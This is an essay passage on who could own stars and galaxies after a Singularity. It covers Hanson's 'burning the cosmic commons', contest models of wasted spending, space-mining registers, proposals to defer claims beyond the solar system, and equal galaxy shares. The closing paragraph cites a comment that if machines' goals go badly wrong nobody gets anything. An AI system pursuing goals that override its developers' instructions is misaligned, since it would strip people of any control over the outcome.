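Leaving the stars unowned could also be wasteful. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes how colonists would behave if they spread from star to star and nobody owned the stars ahead. The colonists at the front are descended from those who left early, flew fast and launched many ships. Over many generations, the front therefore fills with colonists who use up each star's resources to reach the next one sooner, even if most people would have preferred otherwise. They may leave little behind for anyone who wants to stay.

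In a standard model of contests, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal competitors together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend nine-tenths. On Ord's figures, an agreement on who gets what could therefore save far more than a short delay would lose.

Such an agreement would have to bind people before they launched their probes, because a patrol sent a year later could never catch probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. The rest of the world would also have little left to bargain with once somebody controlled enough of the Sun's output to launch them.

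Most current proposals address much smaller projects. In 2019 an international group that met in The Hague suggested a register in which a company could obtain a temporary right to mine a limited area. The group wanted the benefits shared, but not through compulsory payments. A United Nations working group is due to finish recommending principles in 2027. Closer to the scale of a Singularity, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought have suggested that nobody should claim resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. This would give people time to work out how to divide them.

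The obvious approach is to divide the galaxies equally, which would give each person alive today two and a half of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies. People who never left Earth could still gain from expansion into space by selling their galaxies to buy, for example, a better house. But if every new mind also received a share, owners could claim more by making copies, which is the problem Bostrom found with any common pool. Fixing the shares on a particular date would avoid that, but everyone born or built later would have to depend on gifts and wages.

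A comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, a post about whether such claims could mean anything, argues that they depend first on the machines' goals. If those goals go badly wrong, the commenter writes, nobody gets anything. If they go right, that may only mean that the machines follow their developer's written instructions in the spirit the company intended. A share in a distant galaxy would then be worth something only if those instructions told the machines to respect it.
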